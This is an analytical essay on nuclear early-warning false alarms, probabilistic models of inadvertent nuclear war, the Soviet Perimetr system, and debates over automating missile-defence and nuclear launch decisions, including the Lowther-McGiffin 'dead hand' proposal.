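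NORAD provided better figures in 1984. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reproduced NORAD's yearly counts of emergency conferences. The lowest of the three levels is the missile display conference, which officers hold to examine something a sensor has picked up. NORAD counted routine missile display conferences separately from those about a possible threat.

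| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate depends on which column of the table one counts. Possible threats averaged 143 a year, or one every two and a half days, while threat assessment conferences averaged less than one a year. In 1986 the Center for Defense Information, a research group founded by retired officers, published a much larger total of 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984. That total almost certainly counts routine conferences, because those in the table add up to 17,796, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, a typical number for one year. Hart and Goldwater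 found that all 3,703 routine conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980 came from a real physical event or a change to the sensors, so few officers would have called them false alarms.

The number of possible threats rose sixfold in six years, but this does not show that the sensors were getting worse. Marsh gives three other explanations: new sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

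Even the last column is an unreliable measure of how often sensors fail, because for 1979 and 1980 it includes the falling rocket body and the Soviet submarine exercise as well as the two errors in NORAD's equipment. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computer and communications faults produced false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these faults before June 1980.

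The Soviet record is even thinner. Podvig writes that documents on accidents hardly exist, and that most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. But without a count of the minor ones, nobody outside Russia can work out a false-alarm rate.

### When two sensors agree

In a 1971 study, McDonnell Douglas dismissed the danger that a false alarm might start a war. It called the chance of a false alarm from any single warning system "negligible", and the chance of simultaneous, matching false alarms from two systems measuring different phenomena "infinitesimal". It also argued that a serious attacker would have to hit bomber bases and command centres in the first few minutes, so nuclear explosions would confirm the warning before any Minuteman missile left its silo.

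The claim about single systems looks weak given that there were six threat assessment conferences in three years. The claim about two systems has held up better, since none of the four alarms described in the previous section involved a satellite and a radar both detecting the same nonexistent missile. But it covers only the sensors, and the most alarming American cases came from the computers behind them. The argument about explosions is reassuring only if the president waits for them, which would mean not launching on warning.

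Marsh calculated the "infinitesimal" probability by assuming that all the sensors together produce one false alarm a year, at random times. A second false alarm would have to follow within 27 minutes, which is a missile's half-hour flight minus the three minutes needed to carry out the launch order. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, so a double false alarm would occur at most once in about 19,467 years.

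In the invented example, two false alarms fall on the same day about once in 365 years. Marsh's figure is much longer only because it uses a 27-minute window instead of a day. Using Marsh's figure would raise the chance that two alarms on an ordinary day mean a real attack from 12 percent to 87 percent.

But a narrower window does not protect against a shared cause, because a shared cause sets off both alarms at once. If one in ten of the yearly false alarms had such a cause, a double false alarm would occur about once every ten years, and the 87 percent would fall below 0.4 percent. The two-sensor rule therefore depends almost entirely on the sensors being independent.

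Using different physical effects to detect missiles keeps the sensors independent of each other, but it gives less protection against failures in the things they share, such as computers, software, communications lines and staff. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. The radars watching for ICBMs reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results. SAC and the Pentagon could therefore receive radar confirmation of an ICBM attack only through NORAD's computers.

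Some of the sharing continued in later systems. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 Strategic Command rulebook, parts of which may since have changed. The same satellites and some of the same ground stations fed both the warning system for North America and a separate one for commanders overseas, so matching reports from the two systems might have come from the same satellite's data. The overseas commanders accepted more false reports in return for speed, because shorter-range missiles arrive so soon. As a safeguard, the overseas system required an operator to act twice before releasing a report, but a site commander could reduce this to a single action in a crisis.

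Crises weakened the two-sensor rule in another way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair's account, in which NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed any two of the three for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to produce that assessment.

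Bayes' rule does not support this shortcut. Intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack should raise the prior probability of an attack, but in the example this brings the probability after a single alarm to 27 percent, compared with 99 percent after two alarms.

NORAD also worried that a sensor might be sabotaged. Barrett and colleagues report, again from Blair, that in a nuclear crisis it would therefore have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack. Together, these two rules could have led NORAD to issue a high-confidence warning based on a tense week and one broken sensor, even if no missile had been detected.

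Deliberate deception is harder to allow for, because an intruder does not act at random. Someone who broke into the place where satellite and radar data come together could insert the same false missile into both sets of data, and could wait for a crisis, when leaders are readiest to believe it. If such an intrusion and a real attack were equally likely on a crisis day, two matching alarms would mean only about an even chance of a real attack, however well both sensors worked. Marsh accepts that sabotage would shorten the 19,467 years but does not estimate by how much.

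### Models of inadvertent war

Inadvertent nuclear war is a war that a state starts because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate how likely such a war would be in a crisis. They concluded that if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning, about half of all lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

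Their concern was that the time to decide might run out before officers had explained the alarm. Barrett and colleagues built on this approach and assumed that most alarms are resolved quickly while a few drag on, so that the chance of one remaining unresolved shrinks exponentially:

*chance that an alarm is still unresolved = e^(−w/y)*

Here *w* is the number of minutes available and *y* is the average number of minutes needed to resolve an alarm. Their central value for *y* is 3.5. At the average rate in NORAD's table, a thirty-day crisis would produce about twelve display conferences on possible threats. If leaders had twenty minutes each time, the chance that at least one alarm would still be unresolved at the deadline would be about 4 percent. With the same sensors, the chance would be 49 percent if leaders had ten minutes and 94 percent if they had five.

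Marsh used the same NORAD figures and concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident, as long as it waited for two types of sensor to agree. Marsh also criticized earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for treating every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if the alarm outlasted the deadline. These criticisms are sound, since most of the conferences concerned something that nobody would have taken for a massive attack, and a president does not have to launch because of an unexplained signal. But Marsh's calculation assumes peacetime and two independent sensors, so it is little help in judging the risk in a crisis in which one sensor is enough, the situation that worried Wallace and colleagues.

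Barrett and colleagues tried to cover both calm periods and crises with a method that engineers use for nuclear power plants. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by analysing the sequences of events that could lead to it. He also warns that it is difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence. Barrett and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events must occur together to produce an outcome and which alternative routes lead to it. They ran the model 10,000 times, taking each uncertain number from a range.

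Their main assumptions were these:

- A US-Russian crisis begins with a probability of between 0 and 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, and lasts 13 to 30 days.
- False alarms arrive at random, at the rates NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1983, and Russia's rates are the same as America's.
- If a false alarm reaches the highest level in a crisis, the chance that the leader launches could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely.
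- In calm times, the chance of a launch comes from a formula based on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. It averages one in three.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of inadvertent war at 2 percent a year on average, with a median of 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent.

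The high end of these ranges depends heavily on assumptions about leaders. An average chance of one in three that a leader would launch on a false alarm in calm times seems much too high, especially if Podvig is right that Soviet leaders meant to wait for explosions. The figure is this high because one case provides so little evidence, and nobody has found that leaders behave this way. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably overestimates some probabilities, but they add that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, so the total might still be too low.

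No inadvertent war occurred in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but this is strong evidence only against estimates of the annual risk above about 8 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for 37 years would be about 47 percent. The record is therefore compatible with the 2 percent estimate, but also with one a hundred times lower.

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later extended the approach to 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes and several types of false alarm. A longer list makes the model less likely to miss a route to war, but it also requires more probabilities that nobody has been able to measure.

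### What better classification changes

Software that better distinguishes missiles from sunlight, satellites and auroras would lower the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule. If the sensor in the example gave one false alarm in ten years instead of one a year, a single alarm in a crisis would mean a 78 percent chance of attack instead of 27 percent. Adding a second sensor that shares one in ten of its false alarms with the first would raise the chance by about as much. On an ordinary day, the better software would raise the chance only from 0.04 to 0.36 percent, so more than 99 in 100 alarms would still be false.

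Operators can lower the false-alarm rate by making the system less sensitive, but then it may miss a real launch. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". The rulebook Hayes describes treats the rate as adjustable but says the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Better classification can reduce false alarms without making the system miss more attacks.

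It is hard to prove that a new warning system has a low enough rate of false alarms. Five years without one would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as 0.6 a year. The rate may also be highest in the early years, since the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms have historically been more common when a warning system is new.

Classification cannot supply the prior, because the chance that Russia will attack today depends on politics and intentions, and there are no past attacks from which to calculate a frequency. But a classifier may contain a prior that nobody deliberately chose. If engineers train it on simulated cases, half of which are attacks, it will start from a prior of one half. For an alarm as strong as the one in the first example, it will then report a 99.7 percent chance of attack, when the correct figure on an ordinary day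 is 0.04 percent. The engineers can correct for this only if someone gives them the real prior.

There has never been a nuclear missile attack for warning software to learn from. Software can learn what a rocket looks like from real launches, because NORAD monitors foreign missile tests and records every detection. But recognising a rocket is not enough to identify an attack, since the one that alarmed Russia in 1995 was a real rocket on a scientific flight. To learn how an attack differs from a test, an accident or a scientific flight, the software would have to rely on simulations, which contain only the kinds of attack that their designers imagined.

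Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that older software built from fixed rules often performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and carefully constructed false data can make them give a wrong answer with high confidence. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, possibly years before a crisis. If the same trained model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one such flaw could cause false alarms in both.

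## What has been automated, from sensors to launch

Software can take part in a nuclear decision at four points: detecting and tracking objects, assessing whether they amount to an attack, recommending a response, and releasing the weapons, which includes transmitting the order to them. Saying that a country has "automated" its nuclear forces means little without specifying which of these functions software performs and how much of each.

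In the United States, machines already have some part in all four.

| Function | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Pick out rocket exhaust in satellite data; calculate from radar echoes where an object will land | Watch for faults and odd readings |
| Assess | Combine and display the reports | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Recommend | Store the prepared strike plans; help planners build new ones | Brief the president on the options |
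| Release | Carry the order; load targets into the missiles | Give the order, check the codes, turn the keys |

Most of this software is the older kind that follows fixed rules, as airline autopilots do. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged software that learns from examples too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. They also expected cautious government bureaucracies to adopt it slowly.

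The four functions are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The Soviet computer that raised the alarm in September 1983 was supposed to detect launches, but it also assessed its own warning, giving it the highest reliability rating. Petrov had to overrule that rating as well as question the sensor. A program that deletes false tracks before anyone looks at them also seems to belong to detection, but each deletion is a judgement that something is not an attack, and the officer never learns that the program made it.

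### Perimetr, step by step

The best-known automation near the launch end is Perimetr, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand". Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically", but the practical problem was communications. In the early years, according to Podvig, the General Staff would have sent launch orders to the missile units over the same network as other military messages. An attack that killed the leaders or cut those lines could have left hundreds of working missiles without an order. The Soviet Union built better links in the following decades, and Perimetr was the last resort if all those links failed. In a test in November 1984, a rocket carrying a radio transmitter relayed a launch order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan. The system went on duty in 1985.

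*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the middle three of the following steps. The first and last come from accounts by people who worked on the system.

1. In ordinary times Perimetr is dormant. In a crisis the leadership, acting through the General Staff, switches it on.
2. A network of sensors looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory: radiation, shaking of the ground and changes in air pressure.
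3. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If the link works, the leaders remain in charge and Perimetr does nothing more.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too. It transfers launch authority to a duty crew in a protected bunker, whose officers would not normally have it.
5. If the crew goes ahead, command rockets take off. They carry transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country. Those missiles can then launch without any action by their own crews.

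Perimetr automates detection and most of the assessment. It has few recommendations to make about how to respond, because planners chose the response in advance. At the release stage a few people have to act, and the steps after that are automated.

Perimetr's assessment is in one way easier than NORAD's, because it looks for explosions that have already happened, whereas NORAD has to judge from heat and radar echoes whether an attack is coming. All of Perimetr's sensors are unlikely to give a false reading at once, since an earthquake, for example, shakes the ground but produces no radiation. Its check on whether the leadership has survived is less reliable, because a cut cable or a power failure produces the same silence as a dead government, and both would be common in a war.

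Schwartz and Horowitz define an automated launch system as one that, once someone has turned it on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. Perimetr does not meet this definition because it still depends on the official in the bunker, so they call it "semiautonomous". Other accounts do not mention the official. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports of a system that would launch missiles automatically, and HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' site, describes it as automatic.

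Part of this disagreement comes from confusing Perimetr with the fully automatic scheme that never entered service. The semi-automatic description of what the Soviet Union built is more credible, because the detailed accounts of the procedure include a crew. But nobody outside Russia knows how much choice the crew had. The officers might have been free to hold back if something looked wrong, or they might have been under orders to launch whenever the conditions in steps 1 to 4 were met, in which case only their presence would make the system semi-automatic.

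### Did Perimetr make waiting easier?

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile-forces colonel who worked on Perimetr, argued that it made a nuclear war by mistake less likely. A Soviet leader who received a warning that might be false would normally have to weigh the risk of starting a war over nothing against the risk of dying before ordering a launch. The leader could instead switch Perimetr on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died. If the alarm was false, nothing would explode, and the General Staff would switch the system off again.

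This is a strong argument about one of the two deadlines a leader faces, the leader's own death, but it doesn't apply to the other, the destruction of the silo missiles. Perimetr can send launch orders only to missiles that have survived, so a government that wants to save its silo missiles is under as much pressure to launch early as before. The Soviet Union could accept this limitation more easily than most countries if Podvig is right that it did not need to save every missile.

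A Russian general's remarks suggest that the reassurance is limited. Viktor Esin (also spelled Yesin) ran the main staff of the missile forces in the 1990s and opposed pre-emption in the Russian debate around 2010. In a November 2018 interview, he said that Perimetr was working and had been modernized. But he also said that if American missiles returned to Europe, Russia would have "no choice" but to give up retaliation for pre-emption, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, which translates a news agency's report of the interview. If Perimetr fully guaranteed retaliation, missiles in Europe would not force that choice.

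The United States also had command rockets. From 1967 to 1991 it kept a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads, to broadcast the launch order if other links failed. Unlike in the Soviet system, no sensor network determined when officers could use the rockets, and the crews who heard the broadcast still had to turn their keys. A few American writers have since proposed a "dead hand" for the United States.

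### The Senate and the boost-phase decision

Around the time of the Perimetr test, Americans were arguing about automating the release of defensive weapons. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as "Star Wars". Missiles were the most attractive targets in their boost phase, while their engines were still burning. The exhaust makes a missile easy to find, and one hit destroys all its warheads before they separate, but the boost phase is short.

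In April 1984 three officials defended the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee: George Keyworth, the president's science adviser; Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency; and General James Abrahamson, the head of the programme. They acknowledged that its weapons might have to fire before the White House could decide, and that a computer might have to make the decision instead. When Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was "out of the decision-making process", Keyworth answered, "I certainly haven't."

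Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a mistake by the system provoked a real Soviet attack, and began by supposing that the president made an error. Cooper interrupted to say that the technology might make it impossible for the president to err. Biden replied that he was now convinced he did not want Cooper running the programme.

The officials were right about the time. A modern solid-fuelled missile burns for about as long as the Minuteman III, 173 seconds, so the boost phase could be over before the alarm reached a command centre. A faster link straight from the satellite to the weapon would help only a little. If the system needs 45 seconds to detect a launch and work out a track, and an interceptor 200 miles away needs 80 seconds to arrive at 2.5 miles a second, 48 seconds are left for everything else. The big liquid-fuelled Soviet missiles of the 1980s burned for around five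 minutes and would have left about three minutes, though the Soviet Union could have shortened that time by building faster-burning rockets.

No president could be told, understand and decide in 48 seconds. A president can, however, decide beforehand when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. That is a human decision about a rule rather than about a particular missile, and firing under that rule would be automated release by the definition used for nuclear weapons.

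### Could anyone trust the software?

While the senators worried about who would decide, computer scientists doubted that anyone could know whether the software worked. Neumann (1985) collected much of their argument in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an early e-mail digest. The argument began when David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from the Pentagon's panel on computing for the missile shield.

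Press reports said that Parnas had called the software impossible to write. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected that no principle of computer science showed this. Parnas answered that he had claimed only that nobody could know with confidence that the program met its specification, or that the specification was right, because a realistic test would have required a nuclear war.

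Martin Moore, who had written software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, thought this argument would also rule out systems already in use. Nobody could fully test his system, since that would mean blowing up rockets for practice, and nobody could fully test the early-warning system the country already relied on. He said engineers should make such systems reliable instead of avoiding them, because sooner or later some system would get "life-and-death authority over the entire planet".

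The country already depended on software it could not fully test, as Moore said, but the warning system had run for years with people checking its output, which is how they found the errors of 1979 and 1980. Software that fires by itself acts before anyone can check its output. Jim Horning, another computer scientist, visited the panel in August 1985 and heard a suggestion to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and observe it. Someone objected that this would not exercise the modes that mattered. Horning also heard that reliability mattered less than critics thought, because a battle would last a few minutes and the system would be used once at most.

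Better tools since then, including programs that check mathematical proofs about code, have weakened the first half of Parnas's argument. These tools can show that software meets its specification, but not that the people who wrote the specification imagined the right attack.

The panel also heard that the lasers would not penetrate the atmosphere, so a malfunction could at worst hit a harmless launch or a satellite. That limit would not hold if the shield included the nuclear-powered lasers that the physicist Edward Teller favoured. Biden's worry still applies, because a satellite destroyed by mistake might be a Soviet warning satellite, and its loss could look like the start of an attack.

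### The question returns with Golden Dome

Space-based interceptors are again part of American plans. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during boost, as part of the shield now called Golden Dome. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* puts the expected cost at $185 billion, with a first capability in 2028 and the full system in 2035. The Space Force has awarded billions of dollars in contracts for prototype interceptors. Firefly Aerospace, which hopes to supply the project, advertises "autonomous command and control" among its products.

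The timing problem that Keyworth and Cooper described remains, and solid-fuelled missiles in Russia, China and North Korea make it somewhat worse. Far better computers reduce how much of the 173 seconds the machine needs, but not how much the president needs. Golden Dome therefore raises Tsongas's question again, and the answer is still that the president's part comes before the attack. The weapons would be non-nuclear, so this differs from automating a nuclear launch, but a machine would still be firing at a nuclear power's rockets within a minute of detecting them.

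### *Johnson v. Weinberger*

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, was disturbed by the arrival of American cruise missiles in Britain. On 29 February 1984, while the Senate was arguing about defensive weapons, Johnson sued the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and asked a federal court in California to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility advised Johnson on the suit.

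The complaint, which Neumann's digest reprinted, defined launch on warning as any set of procedures under which missiles that cannot be recalled might be launched after an electronic warning but before hostilities were confirmed. It alleged that the time to respond was too short for "competent judgment" by the president or anyone acting for the president, so the system was "essentially autonomous" and a computer error could start a war. This, it argued, took away Congress's power to declare war and the president's ability to command the forces. A separate count relied on the United Nations Charter.

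The district court dismissed the suit in July 1984 as not justiciable, meaning unsuitable for a court to decide, and Johnson appealed. Both sides were under pressure at the hearing a year later, which is recorded in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985).

John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether launch on warning belonged before judges, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Instead of defending the policy itself, he relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain matters to the elected branches. The Supreme Court set out its tests for the doctrine in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Penrose argued that the Constitution assigns military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and that judges had no workable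 standard for deciding such a case. He added that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it.

The judges questioned this. One told Penrose that an appropriation did not count as congressional approval of anything. When Penrose called a nuclear launch a military action limited in time, a judge remarked that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". They also pressed Claudia Brisson, Johnson's lawyer, on whether the capability existed or was only possible, and she wavered. A judge suggested that the ability to respond quickly would be a powerful deterrent. Penrose added that a missile from a submarine close to Washington might land in three minutes, and that Johnson's reading would forbid Congress and the president to prepare for such an attack.

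When a judge asked whether Congress could fix the problem, Brisson conceded that a vote by Congress would answer the complaint about the power to declare war. It would not resolve the other complaint, that the president had handed the decision to a computer and could no longer exercise discretion.

No court later ruled on whether Johnson was right. The dismissal does not imply that the judges found the system safe, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether it may hear the case.

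The claim that a computer would declare war was too strong, because the launch-under-attack option in the American war plan needed an order from the president. Johnson's argument about time was better. A president who has a few minutes, sees only what the machines have processed, and chooses from a short list that planners wrote years before may have the legal authority to decide but exercise little judgment.

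In *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in a left-wing science magazine, Schaefer (1981) described the system as leaving the decision "entirely to machines", but noted that most proposals let the president say yes or no. Schaefer quoted Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who in 1969 had objected to a "preprogrammed President". William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief under Carter and an enthusiast for military electronics, said he could not discuss launch on warning "without breaking into tears".

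Schaefer also interviewed Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament institute. Forsberg predicted that the United States would never build a fully automated launch system, but would build interlocking procedures for assessing and responding to a warning, and make them steadily smoother until it could launch its missiles while under attack. Forty-five years later, this describes the American system better than Johnson's or the Pentagon's account does.

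### What the United States is building now

Current American projects mostly concern detection and assessment. Agahi (2026) describes several in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. This is a detection task, though like any filter it involves some hidden assessment. The software would help most with errors like the October 1979 alarm off Oregon, but it would not help when the object is a real rocket, as in the Norwegian case.

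Researchers are also studying software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for patterns in sensor readings that suggest a faulty instrument. A report of a faulty sensor would normally make officers more cautious. But under the crisis rule that Blair described, in which NORAD counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, the same report would make them more likely to believe an attack was under way.

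In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, went further and announced plans for software to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. The software would produce at least a first draft of the threat assessment, but people would still judge whether a threat was real.

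Fusion can make warnings more reliable only if officers still have the separate feeds that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Without them, a fault in the fusion software would look like agreement between satellite and radar. Adding intelligence to the fused data also risks counting the same grounds for suspicion twice, once in the software's output and again in the judgment of an officer who already expects an attack.

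Some tools assess strategic warning, the signs of a possible attack that appear before any launch. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 with a product called Ambient, of which 25,000 proved accurate. That 78 percent accuracy is almost no evidence of how well Ambient would predict a nuclear attack, since most of the events were presumably much more common. In a more relevant example, the company says its software helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that someone could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. If the software instead mistook harmless activity for nuclear preparations, it could make a later false alarm more believable.

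### Strategic Command and the recommending function

The evidence on recommendation is thinner and comes largely from job advertisements. The New Republic found these for work connected with Strategic Command:

- General Dynamics wanted an engineer to use machine learning to make command and control less complex.
- A contractor called DEFCON AI wanted an expert to help model strategic forces, planning and "operational decision frameworks" in simulations.
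- Lockheed Martin wanted a research engineer at the command's headquarters to bring AI into the deterrence mission.
- Another listing sought an adviser on AI for planning Tomahawk cruise missile missions.

Modelling and mission planning count as recommendation because they shape the options that someone will later choose from. That would normally happen months before a crisis, when planners have time to check the results. A tool that ranked options for the president during an attack would be a much bigger step, and these advertisements do not show that anyone has built one. The General Dynamics listing is too vague to classify. The Tomahawk today carries a conventional warhead.

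In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. His command thus wanted machines in the first three functions, and the United States has pledged to keep a human in the last. There is no public evidence of an American project to automate the release of nuclear weapons. The 2019 forecast by Horowitz and colleagues now looks only half right. Machine-learning software has moved into warning faster than they expected of a cautious bureaucracy, but in roles where a person still reviews the result.

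### Russia and China

Russia has said more about modernizing its command system than about AI. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was, The Moscow Times reported. Together with Esin's remark about Perimetr, this shows that Russia is investing in the release of nuclear weapons, especially in getting a launch order through, but not that it has removed people from giving the order. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes a command centre that manages nuclear weapons on the decision of the highest political and military leaders.

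Russia also has an automated weapon that does not fit any of the four functions. Poseidon, which Putin announced in 2018, is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. Its autonomy begins after release, when it has to navigate and avoid defences for days. A ballistic missile also guides itself, but its flight lasts only half an hour, which leaves less time for something to go wrong. Horowitz and colleagues warn that uncrewed nuclear vehicles might get out of control or be hacked.

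China's known progress is in detection, where it has new warning satellites. There is almost no public information on whether Chinese warning centres use machine-learning software to assess the satellites' data. Because China is building its warning system in the 2020s, it has less old rule-based equipment to replace than the United States or Russia.

Russia and China have objected in a joint statement that Golden Dome would encourage weapons for "left-of-launch" attacks, which destroy or disable missiles before they take off. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, has said that such attacks will be a core part of it. AI makes them more plausible because it can search large amounts of satellite imagery and other data for mobile launchers. A Russian or Chinese officer who fears losing missiles to such an attack may get no warning from a rocket's exhaust. The only signs may be scattered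 evidence of sabotage, cyberattack or conventional strikes, which the officer would have to assess without a satellite or radar designed to detect them.

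## The argument that short warning requires automated launch decisions

The best-known case for letting a computer order American nuclear retaliation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They had designed courses on nuclear command and control for the US Air Force, and the work left them worried that a president would run out of time to respond.

### What Lowther and McGiffin proposed

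Lowther and McGiffin start by arguing that each new generation of weapons, from bombers to land-based missiles to submarine missiles, has left leaders less time to respond. They call this attack-time compression. They think hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are shortening that time again, and that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide.

They proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. A computer would then detect an attack, pick the matching preapproved response and send the order. In a reply to critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) called this sequence "decide-detect-direct".

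The American system would launch on warning, acting on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, without anyone making a decision after the alarm. Despite the title, it is not a dead hand like Perimetr, which waits for nuclear explosions.

Artificial intelligence was the last of four options in the article. The first was a force better able to survive an attack, for example with missiles on roads and railways. The second was to strike first on strategic warning. The third was to station missiles near an adversary's borders, so that its leaders had as little time to decide as the president and might prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that which option the country chose was "not our primary concern".

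Most readers noticed only the fourth option. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button", and Lowther complained that critics had made a straw man of the article. Field's summary fairly describes the fourth option, but not the whole article. Lowther and McGiffin have not dropped the idea. War on the Rocks published their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in March 2024, and in *Enhancing Decision-Making*, an episode of the deterrence podcast NucleCast, McGiffin argued for a dead hand together with AI tools that would help people decide faster.

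The case for automated launch depends on four premises:

1. New weapons leave less time than people need to detect an attack, decide and give the order.
2. Deterrence fails unless the order to retaliate goes out before the attack lands.
3. No other remedy is good enough.
4. A machine can make the decision reliably enough.

All four claims must be true for the argument to hold. If any is false, the United States might still want faster computers in its command system, but it would not need a computer that launches nuclear weapons.

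### Less time than people need

Luke O'Brien (2019), a weapons analyst and Army reservist, rejected the first premise in *Whither Skynet?*. He pointed out that a glider such as Russia's Avangard is slower over long distances than an ordinary ICBM. The Poseidon torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines can threaten Washington, but they could do that in the Cold War too. O'Brien thinks Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defences, which is how Putin has presented them.

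He is right about flight times, but he gives little weight to how late radars detect a glider. Lowther and McGiffin's most dramatic figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. They quote Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 340 miles in six minutes, so the figure applies to a launch from a ship or submarine fairly close to the target. A ballistic missile fired from the same place would take about as long.

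But warning time can be too short even if recent weapons have not shortened it. By the estimates given earlier, a president who waits for radar to confirm an ordinary ICBM attack has about six minutes left, and that has been so for decades. O'Brien's objection refutes the claim that recent weapons have created an emergency, but any leader who has to decide before impact still has very little time.

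### Whether retaliation must be ordered before impact

The obvious objection to the second premise is that an attacker who destroyed every silo would still have to expect retaliation from submarines at sea. A single submarine carries enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

Lowther replies that a submarine needs an order to launch its missiles. He distinguishes the "thick line", the full peacetime communications network, from the "thin line", the smaller part meant to survive a nuclear attack, and fears that both could fail before a president has weighed the options and responded. The National Interest's *Would America Survive a Nuclear First Strike?* (2024) raises the same worry, arguing that if nobody is left alive to fire the weapons, there might as well be none.

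The reply is good, but it supports automated launch less than Lowther supposes. A launch computer also needs working sensors and a working link to the forces. If the thin line has failed, neither a computer's order nor a president's will reach them. Automation helps only when the warning has arrived, the links still work and the person in charge is too slow, a period of a few minutes at most. In the worst of the Pentagon's 1981 scenarios there was no such period, because the first attacks came at about the time the warning would have reached a command centre.

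The fear of decapitation is also a reason to build a different kind of automated system. One like Perimetr, designed to act only after the leaders are dead and communications are cut, would address this danger without relying on a warning of attack. Launching before impact makes sense only if the aim is to save the silo missiles, or if no part of the command system would survive.

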